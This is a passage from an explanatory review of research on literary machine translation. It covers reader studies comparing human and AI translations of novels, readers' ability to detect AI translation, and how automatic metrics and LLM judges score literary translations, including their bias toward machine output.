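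They next studied how 103 Catalan speakers and 120 Dutch speakers responded to *2BR02B*, the Vonnegut story whose translations they had already scored for creativity. Each participant read one randomly assigned version, either human, post-edited or raw machine translation, except for 30 of the Dutch speakers, who read the English original. Afterwards they answered questions about how absorbed they had been, how much they had enjoyed the story and what they thought of the text as a translation.

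The table shows mean ranks. The researchers ranked all the readers in a language group from the lowest score to the highest, then averaged the ranks of those who had read the same version. Higher is better, but the figures are only comparable within a row.

| Readers | Measure | Human | Post-edited | Raw machine | English original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | Engagement | 65.6 | 48.3 | 41.7 | not tested |
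| Catalan | Enjoyment | 62.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 | not tested |
| Catalan | Opinion of the translation | 62.6 | 51.6 | 41.5 | not tested |
| Dutch | Engagement | 58.3 | 65.6 | 45.5 | 72.9 |
| Dutch | Enjoyment | 58.6 | 64.5 | 48.0 | 71.0 |
| Dutch | Opinion of the translation | 51.4 | 55.5 | 29.8 | not applicable |

The Catalan readers found the human version significantly more engaging than either of the others. The Dutch readers rated the post-edited version higher than the human one on all three measures, though none of the differences was significant. This surprised the researchers because the Dutch reviewers had found about three times as many error points in the post-edited version as in the human one.

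One possible explanation is that Dutch readers are used to English books and don't mind a translation that stays close to English. *To MT or not to MT* (Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas, 2025) cites market research in which 41% of Dutch readers said they regularly read books in another language, mostly English. Another possible explanation is that the Dutch human translation was less impressive than the Catalan one, as the reviewers had thought. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two groups differed in translators, machine systems and reading habits as well as language.

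Raw machine translation did the most harm to readers' sense of following the story. It did not significantly reduce their sympathy for the characters or their feeling of having entered Vonnegut's world, in either language. One reader noticed that the phrases seemed disconnected but couldn't tell whether the translation was the cause, because the story was so surreal.

At the end, the researchers revealed how each text had been produced and asked readers what it was worth. Both groups would pay significantly more for the human translation than for the raw machine version. The Dutch readers also ranked the human translation above the post-edited one, though the difference was not significant. They had not done so when judging the text alone, so knowing that a professional had translated it may have raised its value.

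### Eight readers and an eye tracker

Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas used the Dutch versions of the same story to find out where readers focus. They recruited eight people, two for each translation and two for the English original, and recorded how long their eyes rested on each word. They were mainly interested in "units of creative potential", the places where a translator has to solve a problem. For example, where Vonnegut has "Never, never, never", the machine repeated *nooit* three times, while the human translator wrote *werkelijk waar nog nooit*, roughly "really and truly never".

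Readers looked at these places for longer than at the rest of the text. The increase was largest in the human translation and smallest in the raw machine translation. In interviews, readers of the human version praised some of the solutions for wordplay and metaphors, so the researchers suggested that the extra attention came with enjoyment. A reader of the post-edited version said that no Dutch person would have written it like that. The two who read the raw machine version laughed at it, and one said, "It almost becomes poetical how bad it is." Both eventually began to skim.

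People also look longer at words that confuse them, so eye movements alone don't show that readers enjoyed the text. With only two readers per version, one slow reader can easily be mistaken for an effect of the translation. Groups this small can also produce odd questionnaire results. Readers of the raw machine version had the highest average comprehension score, 9.5 out of 10, but rated their enjoyment at 2.2 out of 7.

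### Fifteen new novels

These experiments all used neural systems that came before LLMs. LAIT (Literary AI Translation), a 2026 study described in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, used much stronger models and much longer texts. It compared published English translations of the openings of 15 acclaimed novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese, with new machine translations. Each excerpt was nearly 8,000 words, or about 30 pages. Fourteen of the published translations came out between May 2025 and March 2026, so the models were less likely to have learned from them. The exception was Olga Tokarczuk's *The Empusium*, from September 2024.

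Two models shared the machine translation:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 studied the excerpt and wrote guidelines on matters such as register and terminology.
2. GPT-5.4 translated it in sections of up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. GPT-5.4 checked each section for faithfulness and similar qualities, and Claude checked its voice and style. Sections that failed went back for revision, usually no more than twice.
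4. GPT-5.4 reviewed the assembled excerpt for consistency, and Claude revised the parts that still had problems.

The researchers had chosen this method after comparing five methods on 16 other books. Six raters, five of them members of the research team, picked their favourite translation of each book without knowing which method had produced it. The two-model pipeline won five times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translating a whole excerpt and then revising its own draft, won four. The pipeline was therefore probably only a little better than the simpler method, if at all. The AI reviewers still objected to 22 of the 35 final translations that the pipeline produced across the project.

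Fifteen readers recruited through the freelance platform Upwork took part. They reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year. Each reader judged two books, and two readers judged each book. The researchers tried to match readers with genres they liked and paid them $110 per book for about four hours' work.

In the first stage, immersive reading, each reader read one version of the excerpt without interruption, rated it, and guessed whether a person or a machine had translated it. The reader then did the same with the other version and compared the two. For each book, one reader started with the human translation and the other with the machine translation.

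The second stage, close reading, began at least a day later. The researchers divided the excerpts into 386 pairs of matching passages, each about 300 words long, and showed the two versions side by side. Readers highlighted wording they found especially good or poor, chose the version they preferred and explained why. Two readers judged each pair, which produced 772 choices. Readers never saw the French, Polish or Japanese originals.

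### A clear preference in passages, a weaker one in excerpts

| Result | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred excerpt, 30 comparisons | 19 | 11 |
| Clearly better excerpt | 16 | 7 |
| Preferred passage, 772 comparisons | 522 | 250 |
| Strongly preferred passage | 205 | 54 |
| Would probably or definitely read on | 66% | 54% |
| Words marked good, per 1,000 | 107.8 | 68.5 |
| Words marked poor, per 1,000 | 42.9 | 100.7 |

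Readers chose the human version for 63% of the excerpts and 68% of the passages, but only the passage result is statistically significant. The excerpt result is poor evidence of parity because it comes from only 30 comparisons. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 80%, which is consistent with anything from a slight preference for the machine version to a strong preference for the human one. Even if readers preferred the human version two-thirds of the time, an experiment with 30 independent comparisons would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

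The 772 passage choices are not fully independent, because they came from 15 people reading 15 books. The preference was still significant in the researchers' statistical model, which accounted for this (p = 0.006). But readers had already finished both versions and picked a favourite before the second stage, and some may have kept favouring it out of habit, which the model could not correct for.

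The ratings from the first stage avoid that problem because readers gave them straight after finishing each version. Human translations had about four times the odds of a higher rating both for smoothness and for being acceptable as a published book, and both differences were significant. They also scored higher for keeping readers immersed and making them want to continue, but those differences were not significant.

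Readers preferred the machine's version of roughly one passage in three, and 12 of the 15 said afterwards that they had expected the machine translations to be worse or easier to spot. One reader of Haruo Yuki's *The Ark* found the machine's language more natural and its descriptions more vivid, and called the human version boring. In another book, readers liked the machine's "bento containers" better than the human translator's "plastic containers".

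### Where the machine stumbled

The most common complaint about the machine translations was their sentence structure, which came up in 15 of the 30 comments on what readers disliked. Readers described run-on sentences, choppy ones, and passages they had to reread. Complaints about the human translations were more scattered and mostly concerned individual words that seemed unnatural or bland.

The machine sometimes translated too literally. In Marc Levy's *Symphony of Monsters*, it kept the Latin phrase *manu militari*, which is ordinary French for "by force" but puzzles most English readers. The published translation has someone "roughly shoved by a man in uniform". In Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, the machine wrote that "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The human translator, Bill Johnston, wrote that the legs "won't do what they're told to"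 and the eyes "can't make out the world". A reader found Johnston's version far easier and more natural. But someone who knows no Polish can't tell whether Myśliwski's own phrase is as strange as the machine's. If it is, the smoother version might have lost something.

The machine translations were also less consistent. In 41.7% of their passages, readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor, compared with 11.9% of the human translators' passages. In 13 of the 15 books, the amount of poor wording varied more from passage to passage in the machine's version. This matters in a novel because a reader may lose the thread when the prose suddenly becomes awkward. A test that used one or two good passages from each book would not reveal this inconsistency.

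### Different books, different readers

The original language made almost no difference to readers' preferences. They preferred the machine's passages 32% of the time for French, 34% for Japanese and 31% for Polish. That rate varied far more from one book to another, ranging from 4% to 88%.

The 88% was for Asako Yuzuki's *Hooked*, where both readers consistently favoured the machine. The researchers suggest that a published translation may sometimes fall short. Two readers are too few to establish that about any particular book, but the result shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of novel. A company that tested its system only on *Hooked* could have claimed a large win over a professional translator.

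Readers often disagreed about the same book. The published totals imply that both readers preferred the human excerpt for five books, both preferred the machine excerpt for one, and they split over the other nine. They agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance. The order of the versions had no significant effect on their preferences, so it probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

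Readers agreed more about short passages, choosing the same version 63.7% of the time. When both readers thought one version was significantly better, they agreed on which one in 79.5% of cases. Readers seem to recognise many of the same weak sentences but differ over how much these spoil a story. Some tolerate clumsy phrasing if the dialogue is lively, while others lose interest in the plot.

### Guessing which version was human

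After reading a single version, readers guessed its origin correctly 34 times out of 60, which is not significantly better than chance. They recognised 16 of the 30 machine translations and 18 of the 30 human ones. After reading both versions, they identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 comparisons.

Readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were "very" or "extremely" confident of 20 of their 30 final guesses, and eight of those 20 were wrong. Readers who often used AI did no better than those who avoided it. The table shows some of the reasons readers gave for their final guesses, and one guess could have several.

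| Reason for choosing a version as the machine's | Correct guesses (17) | Wrong guesses (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 8 | 9 |
| Sentence flow or grammar | 7 | 4 |
| Literal translation | 6 | 3 |
| Common beliefs about AI | 5 | 5 |
| Voice or emotional tone | 2 | 5 |

Literal phrasing and awkward sentences were among the more useful clues, although the numbers are small. Formatting, such as confusing scene or paragraph breaks, was the most reliable clue, but it has little to do with translation skill. Popular ideas about AI led to as many wrong answers as right ones. Some readers took em-dashes as a sign of a machine, and some thought AI avoids swearing. Readers who relied on voice or emotion were mostly wrong, and described a professional's work as "flat" or "mechanical".

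In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers believed that the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine translation. In one of the two exceptions, a reader preferred the human translation of a French novel but noticed French sentence structure in it and concluded that it was the machine's.

It is difficult to know whether readers' preferences influenced their beliefs about who wrote each translation, or the reverse. A reader who enjoys a translation may assume that a person wrote it. But readers also had to guess the origin of each version before they compared the two, and someone who had decided that one was AI may have judged it more harshly. The researchers had told participants that the study was about machine translation, which probably made them more suspicious than someone who buys a novel in a shop.

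### Why undetectable does not mean equally good

To identify a machine translation, a reader has to notice a difference and know which kind of difference points to a machine. Immediately after reading each version, readers in LAIT rated the human translations significantly higher for smoothness, but on the same questionnaire they could not reliably say which translations were human. They noticed that some prose was awkward, but thought a human translator was as likely to have written it as a machine.

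The final guesses also tell us little beyond the preferences. Readers were right in the 17 comparisons where they preferred the human version and believed it was human. They were wrong in all 11 where they preferred the machine version, because they assumed that the better translation had to be human, so their guesses only repeated their preferences.

Readers could also recognise a machine translation on every page by something like a peculiar way of marking scene breaks, even if its prose was as good as a professional's. Studies therefore need to test separately whether readers can identify the machine version and how good it is.

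The results also don't show that the machine's work was undetectable. Seventeen correct answers out of 30 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 74%, so readers might be guessing, or they might be able to spot the machine almost three times in four.

### Translations into other languages

English is probably the language today's models write best. In a small additional study, the researchers used the same pipeline to translate a Japanese mystery by Masateru Konishi into Spanish, French and Polish, and a *Witcher* novel by the Polish writer Andrzej Sapkowski into Japanese. Five native speakers, two for Polish and one for each of the other languages, compared the results with the published translations.

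The five readers preferred the human version of 103 of 111 passages, or 93%. The French reader accounted for five of the eight exceptions, preferred the machine's version of the whole excerpt, and did not correctly identify the machine translation in the final comparison. The other four preferred the human excerpt and identified the machine translation correctly. One of the Polish readers was certain after about a tenth of the text.

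The Polish readers gave more specific reasons than the English readers. The machine wrote a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles" where the Polish translator had used *nekrolog*, the normal word for an obituary. It also had the heroine of the mystery refer to herself in the third person, which is common in Japanese but sounds childish or strange in many other languages.

Not every objection was correct. The Spanish reader said that the machine's *librerías de viejo*, for second-hand bookshops, was not idiomatic in any kind of Spanish, but it is an established term. Native speakers can be mistaken about their own language, particularly when they suspect that they are reading a machine translation.

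The 93% is only a rough indication because it comes from two books and five readers, four of whom were researchers or volunteers. It is still a reason not to assume that results in English apply to other languages. None of these translations were from English, so the study also doesn't show how well the pipeline would translate an English novel into Spanish or French, a service Kindle Translate offers to English-speaking authors.

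### How far the results reach

The readers of the 15 novels were keen but not typical of all readers. Fourteen were women, and eight were American. Ten read translated fiction only a few times a year or less, so they may have had little patience with unfamiliar names and customs, or with a foreign author's unusual style. People who regularly read translated literature might judge both versions differently.

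A 30-page opening is much longer than the extracts in most earlier tests, but readers might respond differently to a whole novel. They might get used to the machine's style, or they might tire of its uneven passages. The pipeline also had only the excerpt to work from, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already have stronger successors, which may write smoother sentences and make fewer of the mistakes these readers noticed. The preference for human translation in LAIT is good evidence about those two models in early 2026, but the gap may have narrowed since.

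Smoother sentences might not be enough to close the gap in reader preference. The Publisher's *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026) reports Vitalii Vlasiuk's new analysis of the same 386 passages. Vlasiuk, an AI engineer and co-founder of Transept, found that AI systems kept between 89% and 98% of the units of meaning, while the published translators reworked the text far more. If that is right, readers often preferred the freer version without knowing what the translator had changed. Someone who could read the Polish or Japanese might have approved of the changes, or might have regretted losing what they replaced.

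## Can automatic scores recognise a good literary translation?

The reader study behind LAIT cost about $4,000 for the openings of 15 novels. Developers who want to compare dozens of systems can rarely pay that much each time, so they use programs that score translations automatically. For fiction, these scores are useful only if better translations score higher, and they often don't when the comparison includes a skilled human translation.

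### How the scores work

One sentence from the invented story about the old man at the window shows how the main kinds of score differ. The German is *Draußen regnete es in Strömen*. Version A translates it as "Outside it was raining heavily", and Version B as "Outside, the rain was coming down in sheets". Suppose the human reference is "Outside it was raining hard".

BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that a translation shares with the reference. Version A shares four of its five single words, three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

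(4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/4) = 0.67, or 67 out of 100

Version B shares only "outside" and "was" with the reference, and no two adjacent words match, so the product is zero. Most software adds a small correction for short sentences, and BLEU also penalises translations that are shorter than the reference. If the reference had been "Outside, the rain was coming down in sheets", B would have scored 100 and A zero. BLEU rewards resemblance to one translator's choice, so an original solution is likely to score low because other translators are unlikely to have chosen it.

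COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on past human ratings. COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then predicts the score a person would give. MetricX works similarly, but lower scores are better. Both should penalise B less than BLEU does, since "heavy rain" and "rain in sheets" mean much the same. B could still lose points if the ratings in the training data came mostly from news, where literal translation is usually safe.

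Some versions, including COMET-KIWI and MetricX-QE, compare the translation only with the source, without a reference translation. They don't penalise B for differing from another translator's wording, but they also have no human translation as a guide. B turns the German streams into sheets and changes the sentence structure. COMET-KIWI may penalise such changes, as Griebel and Underwood suspected.

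An LLM judge is a general-purpose model instructed to score a translation or mark its errors. It can probably recognise "in sheets" as a normal English expression. But when it has to look for errors, it may still mark the phrase as wrong because the German doesn't mention sheets.

LiTransProQA, a method designed for literature, gives an LLM a list of questions about matters such as literary devices, cultural understanding and the author's voice, and converts the answers into a score. The score depends on how strictly the LLM applies each question. If conveying heavy rain is enough, both versions pass and B gets no credit for its image, but if a translation must keep the original image, B loses points for replacing the streams.

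### Higher scores for the machine

LAIT tested three of these methods on the passages its readers had compared. None of the three used a reference translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered LiTransProQA's questions.

| Method | Better score | Human | Machine | Tau with readers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA | Higher | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.124 |
| MetricX-QE, whole passages | Lower | 8.66 | 8.35 | −0.075 |
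| MetricX-QE, average of paragraphs | Lower | 5.67 | 5.18 | −0.216 |
| COMET-KIWI, average of paragraphs | Higher | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.318 |

All four tests put the machine translations ahead by more than the margin of error, although readers had chosen the human passage 68% of the time. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The negative values here mean there was a weak tendency for readers to prefer the passages with lower test scores. Tau was the same when the researchers kept only the judgements on which both readers agreed, so differences in taste don't explain the result.

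The system that produced the machine translations had reviewed and then revised them using a modified version of LiTransProQA's question list. Their average LiTransProQA score of 0.996, out of a maximum of 1, may partly reflect those revisions. But the other two metrics, which were not part of that review, also favoured the machine translations.

The readers' preferences rested on particular wording. For each version of a passage, the researchers subtracted the number of words a reader had marked as poor from the number marked as good. The reader preferred the version with the higher result in 91.5% of cases. Some agreement is to be expected, because the same person made the marks and the choice.

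A metric's scores can differ from these readers' judgements of a translation and still be accurate. COMET-KIWI and MetricX-QE compare each version with the source, which the readers never saw. If the machine versions were closer to the originals, as Vitalii Vlasiuk's analysis suggests, their higher scores may be partly justified.

That defence works less well for an earlier result, because the judges could read the source. In 2022, Thai and colleagues compared published translations with Google Translate's output. BLEU and a related metric called BLONDE scored Google's version higher in over 60% of cases. BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings, scored the published version higher in 53.6% of cases. The literary translators in the same study preferred the published version 84% of the time.

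### Good solutions marked as errors

In *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) tested whether automatic methods recognise creative solutions. They used three English texts (a poem, an extract from a literary story and an extract from a thriller) and three Russian texts. Professional literary translators produced the human and post-edited versions, and GPT-4o produced the machine translations. The results cover English to Dutch, English to Catalan and Russian to Dutch.

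Translators marked errors, and doctoral students with translation experience identified creative shifts. The researchers combined the errors and shifts into the creativity score used for the Vonnegut story and compared it with nine automatic metrics. The table shows two metrics that can score the human version without a reference translation. Each cell gives the human version's score first and the machine version's second.

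| Direction | Creativity score | COMET-KIWI | LiTransProQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dutch | 62.2 / −15.9 | 76.7 / 77.5 | 22.3 / 21.4 |
| English to Catalan | 30.0 / −31.6 | 63.6 / 71.4 | 14.6 / 21.2 |
| Russian to Dutch | 60.1 / −50.8 | 65.1 / 63.8 | 20.0 / 20.6 |

Across all the texts, no metric had a correlation above 0.2 with the number of creative shifts, and four of the nine had a negative one. The metrics reflected errors somewhat better, with a highest correlation of 0.39. They also agreed with the professionals more on thrillers than on poems.

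Gerrits and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 mark errors in the same translations. These totals add up its marks, and the translators' marks, over the nine texts of each kind:

| Version | Errors marked by translators | Errors marked by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49 | 104 |
| Post-edited | 80 | 110 |
| Raw machine | 157 | 109 |

The translators found three times as many errors in the machine versions as in the human ones, while GPT-5.2 found about the same number in both. Only 28% of the errors GPT-5.2 marked were in places where the translators had also marked an error.

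The translators had given "kudos" to 38 especially good solutions, and GPT-5.2 marked 15 of these as errors. One was the Dutch *klatert*, which suggests splashing water, for "pours". GPT-5.2 also objected when a Dutch translator turned an American "second floor" into *eerste verdieping* ("first floor"), which is correct because Dutch speakers don't count the ground floor. It did not flag the machine translation, *tweede verdieping* ("second floor"), which is one floor too high.

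The largest disagreements were over the Dutch translations of the Russian poem. Based on the professionals' marks, the post-edited version scored 41 for creativity and the raw machine version scored −150. Based on GPT-5.2's marks, they scored −53 and −27, which reversed their order.

This is a small study, with texts of only about 150 words. The translators also marked the errors, so they may have recognised and favoured their own work, which could exaggerate the difference between the human and machine versions. Such bias doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 flagged the correct floor as an error but not the wrong one.

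### Better results when every translation is a machine's

LLM judges performed much better in the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, which includes social media posts and texts full of cultural references as well as poetry and literary prose. Each figure below is an average of several measures of agreement with the human ratings, some for ranking the ten translation systems and others for scoring single passages. Perfect agreement would be 100.

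| Method | All texts | Poetry | Literary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATE, built by the researchers | 80.4 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o, asked for an overall score | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| COMET, with a reference | 69.0 | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| BLEU, with a reference | 64.9 | 54.8 | 67.0 |
| COMET-KIWI, no reference | 42.8 | 52.0 | 43.2 |
| MetricX-24, no reference | 41.7 | 40.5 | 48.0 |

RATE uses four LLM agents. One can search the web for an allusion or a piece of slang, one scores the translation, one compares it with translations already scored, and the fourth selects which of the others to use next. This setup helped overall, but on poetry a single request to GPT-4o did slightly better.

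GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 77.2 to 47.4 when the researchers asked it to list and count the errors. For non-literal writing, an overall impression was a better guide than the error count.

COMET-KIWI and MetricX-QE, two of the methods LAIT used, are in the weakest group here. Across all the texts, COMET-KIWI's ranking of the ten systems had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.06 into English and −0.02 into Chinese). This makes it easier to discount the higher scores it gave the machine translations in LAIT.

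BLEU may agree better with people's scores when a machine wrote most of the reference translation. For most texts, annotators chose the best of five translations by Gemini 3.0 Pro as the reference and edited it if necessary. The Chinese poems had references by professional translators instead, and there the correlation between BLEU and people's scores for individual translations was only 0.06, compared with 0.42 for English poems translated into Chinese. The languages and poems also differed, so the references may not explain the whole gap.

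The good result for LLM judges doesn't contradict the findings of Gerrits and colleagues, because the benchmark contains no human translations. A judge can rank ten machine translations sensibly and still mark down a person's freer translation. The top of the annotators' scale was also "entirely correct, fluent and authentic", so they couldn't rate a brilliant line above a competent one.

### Training a system on the scores

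Developers also use automatic scores to train translation systems. The model writes several translations of a sentence, a program scores them, and the training makes wording like the best-scoring version more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at producing whatever the program scores highly, even where the program is wrong. If the program treats unusual wording as an error, the model learns to avoid it. A similar program will then give the finished system a high score, whether or not people like its translations.

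Automatic and human rankings can differ noticeably. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it lower, for example third for Czech to Ukrainian. This could happen if a system was trained using similar scores or used them to choose among its drafts, though the rankings alone cannot show that this happened.

Lin and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, used LLM scores at nearly every stage of building a literary translation model called LitMT. An LLM from the Qwen family translated sentences from English literature into Chinese, scored its own drafts and revised them, usually until they reached 4.9 out of 5 or stopped improving. The researchers trained LitMT on the best drafts, and trained a second model to predict which drafts had scored higher. They then trained LitMT further by having it generate 16 translations of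 each sentence and rewarding each translation based on the second model's score, with a small bonus for BLEU.

The final test sensibly used a different judge, Claude Opus 4.5. On its 100-point scale, the larger LitMT model scored 69.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.4. A different scoring prompt reversed their order, with LitMT at 75.2 and Sonnet at 77.5. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored its own translations, which came first with both prompts.

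Lin and colleagues had no human judges. They argued that the scores were reliable because four LLMs agreed on 88.9% of comparisons between systems, and because repeated runs gave almost identical results (67.25, 67.25 and 67.23). This shows that the scores are consistent, but not that they measure literary quality, since four models trained on similar text may all score bold translations too low.

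*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence from short original fiction. Its LLM judges strongly preferred their own output, and automatic metrics had almost no correlation with any of the 11 qualities that people rated.

### Do people agree with each other any better?

Human scores are noisy too, so it may be unfair to expect an LLM to match them closely. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared LLMs' agreement with WMT's annotators to the annotators' agreement with one another. It measured both using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

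On WMT's 2025 fiction, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in four of twelve language pairs. It did significantly worse in six, with no clear difference in the other two. The other three LLMs each did better than people in one to three pairs and worse in six to nine.

This is the best evidence here for replacing some human scoring with an LLM. But in nearly every combination of language and text type, agreement was below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. If two annotators often disagree, an LLM can match their level of agreement without being very accurate. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such a result as proof that an LLM can replace a person.

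The LLMs were weakest on the small faults that distinguish one good translation from another. On a scale from 0 to 1, two annotators' agreement on minor errors in WMT's 2023 texts was 0.33, while the best LLM's agreement with the annotators was 0.17. Agreement on awkward phrasing was low even between the annotators, at 0.19, and was 0.13 for the best LLM.

About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators and LLMs were both instructed to give these zero. The annotators did, but the LLMs missed this obvious failure and gave them high scores, apparently because the meaning was right. LLM judges with this weakness might also overlook a translation of a novel that puts a dialect speaker's lines into standard language.

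### Judges built for literature

A more specialised judge might avoid some of these problems. *MAS-LitEval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three LLM agents that follow a text from section to section. One checks that names and recurring terms stay the same, another checks the narrator's point of view, and the third rates style (tone and rhythm). Style counts for 40% of the final score and the other two for 30% each. Following names and viewpoint through a long text is useful for fiction, and most metrics don't attempt it.

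The researchers tested the method on six models' English translations of Korean editions of *The Little Prince* and *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*. They concluded that it captured literary qualities that older metrics miss. But its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of a KIWI metric that doesn't use reference translations, and the two methods ranked all six models in the same order for both books. They acknowledge that they could not confirm that the scores match expert opinion because they had no human judges.

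One of their examples also shows how an old book can mislead a judge. The style agent praised Claude 3.7 Sonnet for "It is only with the heart that one can see rightly". This wording comes from Katherine Woods's 1943 English translation, so Claude had probably reproduced a famous line instead of finding its own solution.

### What a score can support in a claim of parity

An automatic score can help a developer choose between two machine drafts, especially if people have already checked the method on similar texts. It can also direct a human reader to possible problems. In the 2023 texts, agreement between Gemini's and annotators' marks for omissions was 0.30, not far below the 0.36 between annotators. The other three LLMs reached only 0.06 to 0.15. A publisher could use such a tool to look for missing lines, but a clean result would not prove that nothing is missing.

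Similar automatic scores for a human and a machine translation are poor evidence that the two are equally good. COMET-KIWI gave the human and machine translations of the English texts into Dutch almost the same scores, 76.7 and 77.5, while the professionals' creativity scores were 62.2 and −15.9.

These methods have tended to favour machine translations of fiction, so a result in favour of the human translation would be more informative than one in favour of the machine translation, which may only reflect that tendency.

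A study that relies only on LLM judges could make its claim more credible by first testing the judge on human and machine translations in the same language and genre that experts have already compared. The judge should also be unrelated to the models that wrote or revised the translations, unlike GPT-4 in the test of TransAgents.
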